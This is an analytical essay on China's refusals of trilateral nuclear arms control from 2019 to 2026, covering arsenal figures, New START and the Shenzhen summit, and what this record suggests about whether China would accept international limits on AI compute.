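# China's refusal of trilateral nuclear arms control and what it implies for limits on AI

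## Background: nuclear arsenals, AI compute and the argument from precedent

In 2019 and 2020 the United States pressed China to join talks with Russia on limiting nuclear weapons, and China refused. On 8 July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that Beijing would gladly join within a day if Washington agreed to "come down to the Chinese level", but that he did not expect this to happen. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* called the proposal a sure non-starter with the Trump administration. The size of the cut explains why, since the United States would have had to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads to match China, according to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks*.

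China's refusal of trilateral nuclear arms control is relevant to whether it would accept international limits on artificial intelligence. The United States is ahead in AI as well, and a treaty that restrained both countries might keep China in second place. How well the nuclear case predicts the AI case depends on exactly what China refused and why.

### Nuclear arms control and New START

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict the weapons they build, test or deploy. It is more modest than disarmament, which aims to eliminate a weapon altogether, and it does not require the parties to trust each other. Each accepts limits on its own weapons in return for known limits on its rivals'. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* lists the benefits as predictability and avoiding dangerous and costly buildups.

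Both sides can gain these things, but if they start out unequal, they may not gain equally. Here, the weaker side is the party with less of whatever the agreement would limit, and the stronger side is the party with more, regardless of the two countries' overall power. Fu expressed the weaker side's worry in a speech to a European Union conference in November 2020, saying that arms control that raises one country's security at the expense of others is "neither acceptable nor sustainable" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020).

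The size of a nuclear arsenal depends on which warheads are counted. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sort warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads are in central depots and need some preparation before use. Together these make up the military stockpile. The total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which the United States and Russia each hold more than a thousand. Press reports often confuse the stockpile with the total inventory. For example, Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, which is correct only if retired warheads are included.

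The treaty that Washington wanted a three-way deal to replace was New START, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. It dealt only with strategic weapons, meaning those of long range. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its three main limits, which bound each side from February 2018:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
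- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

The limit of 800 guarded against breakout, a rapid advance by a party that secretly breaks or openly leaves an agreement. Without it, either country could have kept a large reserve of empty launchers and filled them at short notice. The treaty did not count stored warheads, including those taken off missiles. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20. To check compliance, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and during some of these its inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it.

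According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), China never joined New START or any other agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Moscow had offered to observe the main limits for one more year, but Washington gave no formal answer, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Neither country is now under a legally binding limit on the strategic weapons it deploys.

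### The three arsenals

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so every figure for it is an outside estimate. The table takes its figures for 2020, the year of Fu's offer, from SIPRI's *Nuclear weapon modernization continues but the outlook for arms control is bleak* and combines them with Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates.

| Warheads | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
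| Total inventory, January 2020 | 5,800 | 6,375 | 320 |
| Deployed, January 2020 | 1,750 | 1,570 | none listed |
| Total inventory, January 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | about 620 |
| Military stockpile, January 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | about 620 |
| Deployed, January 2026 | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |

(The American deployed figure is above 1,550 because SIPRI counts the weapons kept at bomber bases one by one, and adds about a hundred short-range bombs in Europe that the treaty ignored.)

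In October 2020 Fu called the pressure on China "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", arguing that the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's (CGTN, *Fu Cong*, 2020). That ratio holds for total inventories but shrinks if retired warheads are excluded. Wu (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave stockpiles of 3,800 warheads for the United States, 4,350 for Russia and 290 for China, which makes the American stockpile about 13 times the size of China's and the Russian one about 15 times.

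Since then China has about doubled its arsenal. By January 2026 the American total was about eight times China's, and the American stockpile about six times. The United States still had around fifty times as many deployed warheads, the quantity that New START capped, though Kristensen and Korda consider the Chinese number quite uncertain. The US Department of Defense expects China to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even that would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

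Fu also objected to grouping China with the United States and Russia. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which the ministry released as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), he said that there were only two largest nuclear-weapon states and that China belonged in a category with France and Britain. SIPRI's figures for 2020 gave this comparison some support, since France had 290 warheads and Britain 215, but by 2026 China had more than the two combined.

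### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI holder is a state whose developers can build such models or come close. Today the AI holders are the United States and China. Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data on specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the finished model. Compute means the computing power these chips provide.

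Analysts measure AI compute in two ways. One is the total number of operations a job takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The other is capacity, the number of operations a set of chips can perform each second, which analysts often convert into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Capacity multiplied by time gives the total. For example, hardware that performs 10^20 operations a second needs 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, to complete 10^27 operations.

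A treaty to limit AI needs something to count. Ideas and software are hard to count because people can copy them and carry them across borders unseen. Chips are physical objects in large buildings, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspection and continuous monitoring can confirm the number and types of chips in a data center. A chip count is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead count. The resemblance is partly deliberate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, measures capacity in H100-equivalents and follows the style of past arms control agreements so that readers can compare them.

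*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, while the others focus on verification and don't specify a threshold. The strict thresholds, above which training would be illegal, range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Three of the four proposals also set a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Some plans call for a pause, an agreed halt to training more capable systems.

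A cap on compute, unlike a cap on warheads, restricts only an input, which developers turn into capability with varying skill. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined caps on the operations a developer may use in a given period and on the hardware it may own, and found that neither alone was likely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. Compute could also become harder to count if progress in distributed training lets many small clusters together do the work of one large one.

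China controls less compute than the United States. This compute gap is distinct from the capability gap, the difference in what the two countries' best models can do, which people often express as months of lag. A treaty could hold the compute gap steady while the capability gap widened or closed.

### The argument from precedent

Put as a chain of premises, the case for expecting a second refusal runs as follows.

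1. China refused trilateral arms control, meaning nuclear limits negotiated among the United States, Russia and China, because such limits would have fixed its inferiority in place.
2. Limits on AI would likewise fix in place a compute gap that leaves China behind.
3. The weaker AI holder will reason about AI limits as China reasoned about nuclear ones.
4. China will therefore refuse limits on AI.

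Premise 1 is close to what Chinese officials said, but it goes further in saying that China feared a treaty would make the disparity permanent. Fu told Kommersant that China refused because the "huge disparity" between the arsenals left no fair basis for negotiation. In the same interview he denied that China wished to catch up, saying it did not aspire to be a nuclear superpower and would keep its forces at the minimum its security required. A treaty also need not have frozen the disparity. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, said in June 2020 that an agreement setting equal numbers would have to authorise China to build far more weapons than it had.

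When the interviewer asked about secrecy, Fu gave another reason. He said China's force was so much smaller than the one it faced that its deterrent depended on keeping its numbers ambiguous, and a treaty with inspections would end that ambiguity. If this was the real obstacle, the lesson for AI concerns verification more than inequality. The diplomatic record from 2019 to 2026 is the main evidence for choosing between these readings. Vesti.az (2026) reported that in October 2026 the foreign ministry was still calling Chinese participation unfair because of the difference in arsenals. But Xi Jinping's statement for the three-way summit in Shenzhen a month later did not repeat the old demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noted the omission in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

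Premise 2, that AI limits would lock in the compute gap, depends on the kind of limit. A freeze would lock it in, because each side would have to stay at its present level. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP for any single training run would be the same for every country, and a country below it could still build up to it. The relevant evidence is the size of the gap, whether it is growing or shrinking, and calculations of how each type of limit would affect it.

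Premise 3 is the boldest of the four, since it generalises from one country's attitude to one weapon. A state can live with a much smaller nuclear arsenal as long as enough of it would survive a first strike to retaliate. It is not clear that second place in AI offers comparable safety, and if it does not, China might resist AI limits harder than it resisted nuclear ones. On the other hand, AI that escaped human control would endanger both the leader and the follower, which could make the follower keener on limits than the nuclear case suggests. Three kinds of evidence bear on this: the history of other weaker powers that had to decide whether to accept limits, formal models of a race between a leader and a follower, and China's own conduct on AI. An early example of that conduct is the speech of November 2020, four months after the offer to Washington, in which Fu urged negotiations on AI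 and other technologies, aimed at legally binding instruments or codes of conduct that would limit their military use.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to limits offered on similar terms. When China refused in 2020, it named a condition for joining. Fu didn't expect anyone to meet that condition, but a stronger side that wanted an agreement enough could offer something else, such as a different kind of limit, a concession in another field, or less intrusive inspection. How much of the prediction holds for AI depends on what such terms might be and whether the United States could accept them.

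## What was proposed to China and how it answered, 2019 to 2026

### The first approach, 2019

The American effort to bring China into nuclear arms control began on 4 April 2019, when Donald Trump, sitting beside the Chinese vice-premier Liu He at the White House, said it was "ridiculous" that the United States, Russia and China were making hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of weapons, and suggested that the three could stop together. Three weeks later a senior White House official said that the president wanted an agreement with both countries covering "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles", as Reif and Taheran reported in *U.S. Seeks Broader Nuclear Arms Pact* (2019). A Washington Post article reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2019) attributed the president's order to pursue the agreement to irritation at the cost of a new arms race. New START,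 which had less than two years to run, limited only the strategic weapons that the United States and Russia deployed. The new pact would have added China and thousands of warheads that no treaty had ever limited.

On 3 May 2019, Trump told reporters that he had already spoken to the Chinese and that they "very much would like to be a part of that" (Arms Control Association, 2019). On 6 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang said that China would not take part in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement. He cited the "order-of-magnitude difference" between China's force and those of the United States and Russia. He also said that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts, "so as to create conditions for other countries' participation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson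 Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on May 6, 2019*, 2019).

Geng spoke eleven days after the White House official did, when Washington had published no text, figure or agenda. China was therefore refusing the idea of a three-way negotiation rather than particular terms. Over the next seven years, its officials changed the wording many times but nearly always gave the same reason and set the same condition.

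Fu Cong, the arms control director who made the July 2020 offer, had set out China's position more fully on 6 August 2019. The United States had just withdrawn from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), he says that China has "no interest" in trilateral reductions and that it would be neither reasonable nor fair to expect it to join them "at this stage". When a journalist asked what conditions would change his mind, Fu named none and listed the nuclear talks that China did take part in: the negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and regular consultations among the P5, the five states that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognises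 as nuclear powers (China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France). He confirmed to another journalist that the refusal extended to any successor to New START.

In December Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, made a smaller proposal, inviting China to a two-way "strategic security dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and on arms control. Fu said in London on 12 February 2020 that Beijing would answer "soon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russia Talks to Begin Soon, U.S. Says*. On 6 March a ministry spokesman said China was "always open to bilateral exchange" on strategic security, but China had still not replied to the invitation, as Reif and Bugos noted in *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (2020). Trump had promised "a bold new trilateral arms control initiative" the day before, but a State Department official briefing reporters on it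 would not describe its goals.

### The empty seats in Vienna

In April 2020 Trump appointed Marshall Billingslea as his special envoy for arms control. On 21 May, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Billingslea said that China was likely to at least double its stockpile, no longer wanted a minimal deterrent, and hid its plans behind a "great wall of secrecy". He argued that a three-way agreement was the best way to avoid a three-way arms race. He answered China's argument about numbers by calling the idea that it need not negotiate until it had built up to American and Russian levels "an outdated display of Cold War logic" (Morrison 2020, *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

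That comes close to asking China to accept a limit while its arsenal was still small. Billingslea did not say what the limit would be or whether the United States would reduce its own arsenal to the same level. A Chinese official could have suspected that the aim was to hold China well below the United States and Russia, and nothing in the speech ruled that out.

On 8 June Billingslea invited Beijing to the talks he was about to hold with Russia in Vienna. Hua Chunying, another ministry spokesperson, declined the next day, saying China had "no intention of participating" and its position was "very clear". Just before the talks opened on 22 June, Billingslea tweeted a photograph of the table with Chinese flags in front of empty seats and wrote that China was a no-show. Reif and Bugos (2020) record the replies in *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. Fu called it "an odd scene" and wondered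 how low the Americans could go. His colleague Zhao Lijian called it unserious and unprofessional, and pointed out that the flags had the wrong design.

RFE/RL reported that Billingslea later said the Chinese had not only stood up the United States and Russia but "stood up the world". The complaint was odd because China had publicly declined to attend thirteen days before the meeting, and CNN noted that nobody had expected it to come. The photograph shows how the administration wanted the refusal to look, but little about the refusal itself.

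### Fu's offer and the American "welcome"

At a briefing on 8 July, sixteen days after the Vienna photograph, Fu made his offer to join "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Washington chose to treat this as an opening. The same day, Billingslea told a European Union forum that "it sounds a little like we're pre-negotiating". On 9 July the State Department's spokesperson, Morgan Ortagus, said the United States "welcomes China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations", and proposed face-to-face meetings in Vienna as well as talks between China and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2020), American officials did not regard the demand for a steep cut in their own stockpile as an obstacle to starting talks.

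The Chinese embassy in Washington answered within hours that Beijing had "no interest" in joining. The next day Zhao said the American statement reminded him of a Chinese phrase, "a bright person who plays dumb", and called trilateral arms control a set of "political tricks". At the end of his full answer, published in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020* (2020), he urged the United States to extend New START and then "further drastically reduce" its stockpile, which would allow other nuclear-weapon states to join *multilateral* disarmament talks. This condition differs from the one Fu had made famous two days earlier. Zhao did not ask for equality with China or promise that China would then negotiate with only the United States and Russia.

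Fu had said much the same at his own briefing. According to Zhou's report for China Daily, *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'* (2020), he asked Washington to extend New START and keep reducing its arsenal "so as to create conditions for other nations to participate". The Arms Control Association saw no change of position in any of these remarks. Fu's line about coming down to the Chinese level is therefore best read as a jibe, and he immediately added that it would not happen. China's standing condition was a drastic reduction of unstated size, which is easier to meet than equality but left Beijing free to call any particular cut insufficient.

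Chinese officials differed in tone about how long the refusal would last. In early August Cui Tiankai, the ambassador in Washington, told the Aspen Security Forum that it was "not yet the right time" for China to join. On 12 October Geng Shuang, by then China's deputy representative at the United Nations, told the General Assembly that China "will never participate in such a negotiation" and would not accept coercion or blackmail. "Never" is the strongest word in the record, but in the same passage Geng based his refusal on the "huge gap" between the arsenals, which could close, and on America's alleged bad faith. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the speech, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020) quotes it at length.

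### What Washington put on the table

The United States never published a proposal addressed to China, and its officials disagreed about what they wanted. On 3 December 2019 Ford told a Senate committee that the president wanted "a trilateral cap on the arsenals". On 10 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said that talks with China did not have to end in a cap on any country's weapons. *Putin Invites U.S. to Extend New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports both statements, as well as the Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov's impression that the Americans were not insisting on reductions and wanted to discuss transparency and "rules of behavior".

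By the time of the Vienna talks, the administration had still not made a concrete proposal or said what it would concede in return for China's participation. On 10 July 2020 Lavrov complained that nothing was on paper about the move to a multilateral format: "Let them at least document what they have in mind". Trump seemed in no hurry to include China. On 30 July he called it "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and said that the United States would deal with Moscow first, after which the two would "go to China together".

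In August, Billingslea dropped the demand that China attend immediately and asked Russia for a politically binding framework that would cover all warheads and leave room for China. He said on 18 August that whatever Washington and Moscow agreed would be "the framework going forward that China will be expected to join". Three days later Zhao repeated that China had no intention of taking part, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shifts Arms Control Strategy with Russia*.

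In October the United States finally added some detail to the framework. It offered to extend New START for a time if Russia agreed to a freeze on both countries' total stockpiles, including the short-range weapons that no treaty covered. Billingslea said that any agreement between the two countries had to be one that Washington could later extend to China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal* lists what was still missing, including which types of warhead would count, how they would be checked and how long the extension would last. Moscow called the offer unacceptable unless it also dealt with missile defense and other matters. According to the published text of his speech, Billingslea (2020), *Arms Control and the New START Treaty*, he was still waiting in mid-November for Russia to settle two basic points, "what is a warhead and how many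 will be allowed under the cap".

In about eighteen months, the United States went from demanding that China attend talks to offering Russia the outline of a freeze. If the same freeze had later applied to China, it would have held the Chinese stockpile at less than a tenth of the American one. Washington could also have meant to extend only the method of counting and inspection, with different limits for each country, or to set a common ceiling that China could build up to. It never said which. Nobody offered China a treaty that would have made its inferiority permanent, so the record does not show that China turned one down, but the October outline suggests Beijing could reasonably have expected one.

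Washington also offered China nothing in exchange. Fu told reporters in July that American missile defenses in Asia, and talk of deploying medium-range missiles there, threatened China strategically (Associated Press, 2020). That month Billingslea assured a Senate committee that the United States would not restrict its missile defenses in any negotiation with Russia, and in August he said that missile defenses were not part of the framework. China had no reason to expect better terms on missile defense than Russia got.

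### Was the invitation a ploy?

From early on, Chinese officials accused the United States of acting in bad faith. In January 2020 Geng called the invitation "a pretext to shirk and shift its own nuclear disarmament responsibilities", as reported in AFP's *China has 'no intention to participate' in arms talks* (2020). In July Fu said that the United States was using China's absence to justify walking away from New START, and that its real purpose was "to get rid of all the restrictions" and pursue military superiority.

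Much of the American conduct fits this. Russia had offered since December 2019 to extend New START without conditions, and a State Department official acknowledged that an extension would take only an exchange of diplomatic notes. The administration withheld the extension and asked for something that its own negotiators had not defined and that China had already refused. Billingslea said in September that if the talks with Russia failed, the United States would be "extremely happy" to let the treaty expire and would start building up its arsenal. In a November speech, he called New START "pure folly" on verification grounds and said the end of the INF Treaty would turn out to be a good thing because China had never been bound by it. CNN reported that American critics had reached the same conclusion as Beijing and thought opponents of arms control had inserted the demand that China join as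 a "poison pill".

A more charitable explanation is that the administration withheld the extension as leverage. In December 2019 John Rood, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that extending New START at once would make it harder to persuade Russia and China to negotiate a broader agreement. This is ordinary bargaining, though it depended on China caring enough about the treaty to be swayed by the threat of its expiry. In August 2020 the administration also stopped insisting that China attend talks immediately. It would hardly have done so if it had only wanted an excuse to let New START die, because China's refusal already provided one. But it replaced that demand with conditions that Lavrov called "absolutely unrealistic".

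Later events count against the simple version of the charge. New START lapsed in February 2026, so there was no longer a treaty to escape, yet Trump kept asking for nuclear talks with China throughout the year. He appears to want a deal of this kind, though he has put little work into its terms. The Chinese suspicion does look well founded in Billingslea's case, and the same administration could have held both motives.

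Either way, American insincerity explains only a small part of the refusal. China had already said no in May 2019, and the first reason it gave was the size of the arsenals. If China suspected that the American offer was a bluff, it could have tested it by agreeing to talks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Counterproductive Response on New START* argues that it should have, since any negotiation that led to a significant cut in American forces would have made a disarming first strike on China's small force less likely. The piece grants that negotiating with an adversary who may be insincere is a risk. By attending, for example, China would have accepted that the fate of a treaty between two other countries depended on its own behaviour. Even so, Beijing passed up an easy way to find out what the Americans would offer.

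### Russia, Britain and France

The United States hoped that Russia would bring China into the talks. Billingslea told his Hudson audience that he expected Russia's help, and he quoted Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, as saying that the United States and Russia could not endlessly negotiate limits while others strengthened their forces. Russia declined to pressure China. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said two days before the Vienna talks, "We will not force our Chinese friends."

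Moscow also demanded that Britain and France join if China did. In December 2019 Lavrov went further and spoke of including "unacknowledged" nuclear-weapon states. In July 2020 Ryabkov called the inclusion of Britain and France a priority. This demand made sense for Russia, because both countries are American allies whose nuclear weapons could strike it but did not count toward New START's limits.

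Russia's demand to include Britain and France exposed a weak point in the American position. France's arsenal was then almost as large as China's, so an argument for including China based on size applied about equally to France. Fu had already remarked in 2019 that Britain and France, like China, thought their arsenals too small for reduction talks, and had asked whether anyone would call them hypocritical. Billingslea replied to the Russians that China's buildup posed a much greater threat than the British and French forces. His answer is defensible, but it rests on the expected growth of China's arsenal, while Chinese officials were talking about its size at the time. By November Billingslea said that Russia had accepted the principle of a multilateral treaty including China and had supplied text, but he conceded that it still wanted Britain and France included.

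### Refusing talks and refusing limits

Up to 2020, China refused to join trilateral nuclear arms control talks, rather than joining them and rejecting the proposed limits. Its conduct in other settings was more mixed.

| Format, 2019–2020 | Subject | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia and China | Reductions or a cap on arsenals | Refused every time |
| United States and China | Strategic security and risk reduction | "Always open" to exchange, but had not answered the invitation by March 2020 |
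| The P5 | Doctrine, strategic stability and nuclear risks | Took part and offered to discuss more |
| Conference on Disarmament and other UN bodies | Disarmament among many states | Took part |

China was thus willing to talk about nuclear weapons when the size of its own arsenal was not the subject. Fu said in 2019 that China had largely initiated the P5 discussions of doctrine and strategic stability, and in July 2020 he offered to discuss "all issues related to strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction" in that forum. China had also helped negotiate a limit, the test ban, which forbids nuclear explosions by every party regardless of the size of its arsenal. But it would not negotiate reductions with the two largest nuclear powers.

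This openness is easy to overstate. Talks in the P5 require little of China, as the group has met since 2010 without producing tangible results on disarmament. China also left the proposal for a two-way dialogue unanswered for months, though that dialogue would not have committed it to any limits either. If China had objected only to being capped at an inferior level, it would have had little reason to avoid a conversation about risk.

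### One meeting with Washington, 2023 to 2024

The next American administration dropped the link that Beijing had complained about. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 without China, and in June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to engage Beijing "without preconditions". That November Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, for talks. Reuters' *China agrees to nuclear arms-control talks with US, news report says* described them as the first of their kind since the Obama administration.

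In its statement about the meeting, the American government spoke of averting "an unconstrained arms race". The Chinese government, in its own statement, called for dialogue "on the basis of mutual respect", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Stewart's side proposed ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but no caps on warheads. In January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the White House's top arms control official, was still waiting for China to respond to the more substantive proposals. By May China had declined a second meeting, according to Semafor's *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*.

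On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese ministry spokesperson, publicly said that China had "decided to hold off discussion" on a new round of consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He added that China would stay in communication on arms control if Washington respected its "core interests". The Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* also reports that the United States objected to linking arms control talks to the arms sales.

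This episode shows that the arsenal gap cannot be the only thing that has kept China away from nuclear talks, which bears on how to read its refusals in 2019 and 2020. The talks involved no third party and no treaty that Washington might be trying to escape, and nobody was asking China to accept fewer warheads than anyone else. China still stopped after one meeting, and the reason it gave was Taiwan, not the size of its arsenal. Taiwan may not have been the only reason, since Beijing had gone months without giving the American proposals a substantive answer before Lin spoke.

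### The end of New START

In August 2025 Trump, back in office, said he wanted to discuss denuclearisation with Russia and China. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join the United States and Russia in nuclear disarmament negotiations. In November the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control, its first full statement on the subject in many years. China's arsenal had roughly doubled since Fu's offer, but the white paper again assigned the main responsibility for disarmament to the countries with the largest arsenals and called on them to make drastic cuts.

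Trump did not take up Putin's offer to keep to New START's main limits after the treaty lapsed in February 2026. He wanted a "new, improved and modernised" deal that included China, according to Al Jazeera's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward".

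The last limits on American strategic weapons were gone, and China's absence was among the stated reasons, as Fu had warned in 2020. That does not prove that anyone had planned it. By 2026 the military argument for counting China's forces was stronger, because its buildup had gone much as Billingslea predicted. But China's refusal to accept limits on its own forces had perversely given Washington a reason to drop the limits on American forces several times as large.

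China kept talking to the United States during 2026, though not about a treaty. In late February an American delegation met Russian officials in Geneva and arranged to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). American and Chinese officials also met quietly on the margins of other gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said he had raised denuclearisation with Xi Jinping and received "a very positive response", but did not want to say that anybody had committed to anything. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* attributes this account to Trump alone. In October the ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again refused trilateral talks, on the same grounds as before.

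### The Shenzhen summit

A month after Mao's refusal, China hosted the first three-way summit of the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Their joint declaration promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. It set no timetable and did not mention negotiating a treaty, as Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that working-level officials would continue to coordinate. Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

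The leaders also repeated a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made famous in 1985, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 2020 Trump's administration had declined to sign it alongside Russia, and Billingslea had said that no future president should put his name to "such nonsense". Trump had since changed his position on the wording, but the sentence didn't require any country to give up warheads, and all the P5 states had already endorsed it in January 2022.

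Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and points out that the three countries already had a nuclear dialogue in the P5. This is a fair criticism of the declaration as a step towards disarmament, but the format was a change in China's position. In 2020 Beijing had insisted that any such discussion take place among the five, and had mocked the United States for setting out chairs for three. Now it accepted a nuclear dialogue among those three, without Britain or France. Its refusal to sit down with the other two had weakened, but it accepted no limits and, at least in public, still refused to negotiate them.

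In a statement that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". He left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Chinese officials choose such phrases with care, so the omission may have been deliberate. It may also have been a courtesy from a host who wanted a smooth summit, or the statement may have been too short to include the demand. Mao's refusal a month earlier makes a considered change of policy less likely.

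Trump gave the most specific evidence that morning, when he told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons and that it had answered, "okay, we'll [stop], but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" According to the Arms Control Association, which quotes the exchange, Trump called such a reduction "a hard thing to do", although he had also said that a country needed only about ten nuclear weapons.

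If this is accurate, China had said it would halt its buildup in return for an American cut of 2,000 warheads. That would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still nearly three times the size of China's. Coming down to China's level, as Fu's offer required, would take a cut of about 3,100. China would then have been willing to stop while still well behind, as long as the gap became much smaller first. It would also still have been demanding deep cuts in private, with a specific number, even though Xi's statement did not mention them.

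The account rests on Trump's word, and he did not say who had made the proposal or when. His record on this subject is poor. In May 2019 he announced that China wanted to join a trilateral deal, and Beijing denied it three days later. The figure could have been a serious opening bid, a debating point like Fu's, or Trump's paraphrase of a general call for drastic reductions.

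## How different limits treat the weaker side

Chinese officials objected to trilateral arms control in general, but different kinds of limits affect the weaker side very differently. The exchange that Trump described in Shenzhen, a Chinese halt in return for an American cut, would have narrowed the gap between the two arsenals, while a freeze on both would have preserved it. Simple arithmetic shows which limits would have left China as far behind as before.

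### The arithmetic

Let S be the number of warheads the stronger side has and W the number the weaker side has. The gap can be measured by the ratio S/W or the difference S − W, and a limit can change one without changing the other. SIPRI's total inventories for January 2020, 5,800 American warheads and 320 Chinese ones, give a ratio of about 18 and a difference of 5,480.

- A freeze changes neither measure.
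- If both sides cut by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same, because S and W shrink by the same factor. The difference shrinks by that percentage.
- If both sides cut the same number of warheads, the difference stays the same but the ratio gets worse, because the cut takes a larger share of W than of S. If each side gave up 320 warheads, China would have none left and the United States would have 5,480.
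- A ratio limit fixes the proportion at whatever figure the parties negotiate, which could be better for the weaker side than the present one.
- The effect of a common ceiling depends on its height. If it lies between W and S, the stronger side has to cut down to it and the weaker side may build up to it. Below W, both sides have to cut and they end up equal. Above S, it restrains nobody at first.

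The table applies these rules to the 2020 figures. The 5 to 1 ratio and the ceiling of 320 are only illustrations.

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a freeze | 5,800 | 320 | 18.1 | 5,480 |
| Cut of 50% each | 2,900 | 160 | 18.1 | 2,740 |
| Cut of 100 warheads each | 5,700 | 220 | 25.9 | 5,480 |
| Ratio limit of 5 to 1 | 3,000 | 600 | 5.0 | 2,400 |
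| Common ceiling of 320 | 320 | 320 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Common ceiling of 600, if China stays at 320 | 600 | 320 | 1.9 | 280 |
| Common ceiling of 600, if China builds up to it | 600 | 600 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, if both reach it | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1.0 | 0 |

(The last row counts deployed warheads only, so it leaves out the American reserve.)

Cutting 100 warheads from each side would have removed 2% of the American inventory and 31% of China's. In practice the effect would have been even more unequal, because the United States could have cut only warheads it had already retired. The SIPRI yearbook for 2020 shows that it had about 2,000 of these, while China had none. Excluding retired warheads, the American stockpile was 3,800, about 12 times China's, and the cut would have raised that ratio to about 17.

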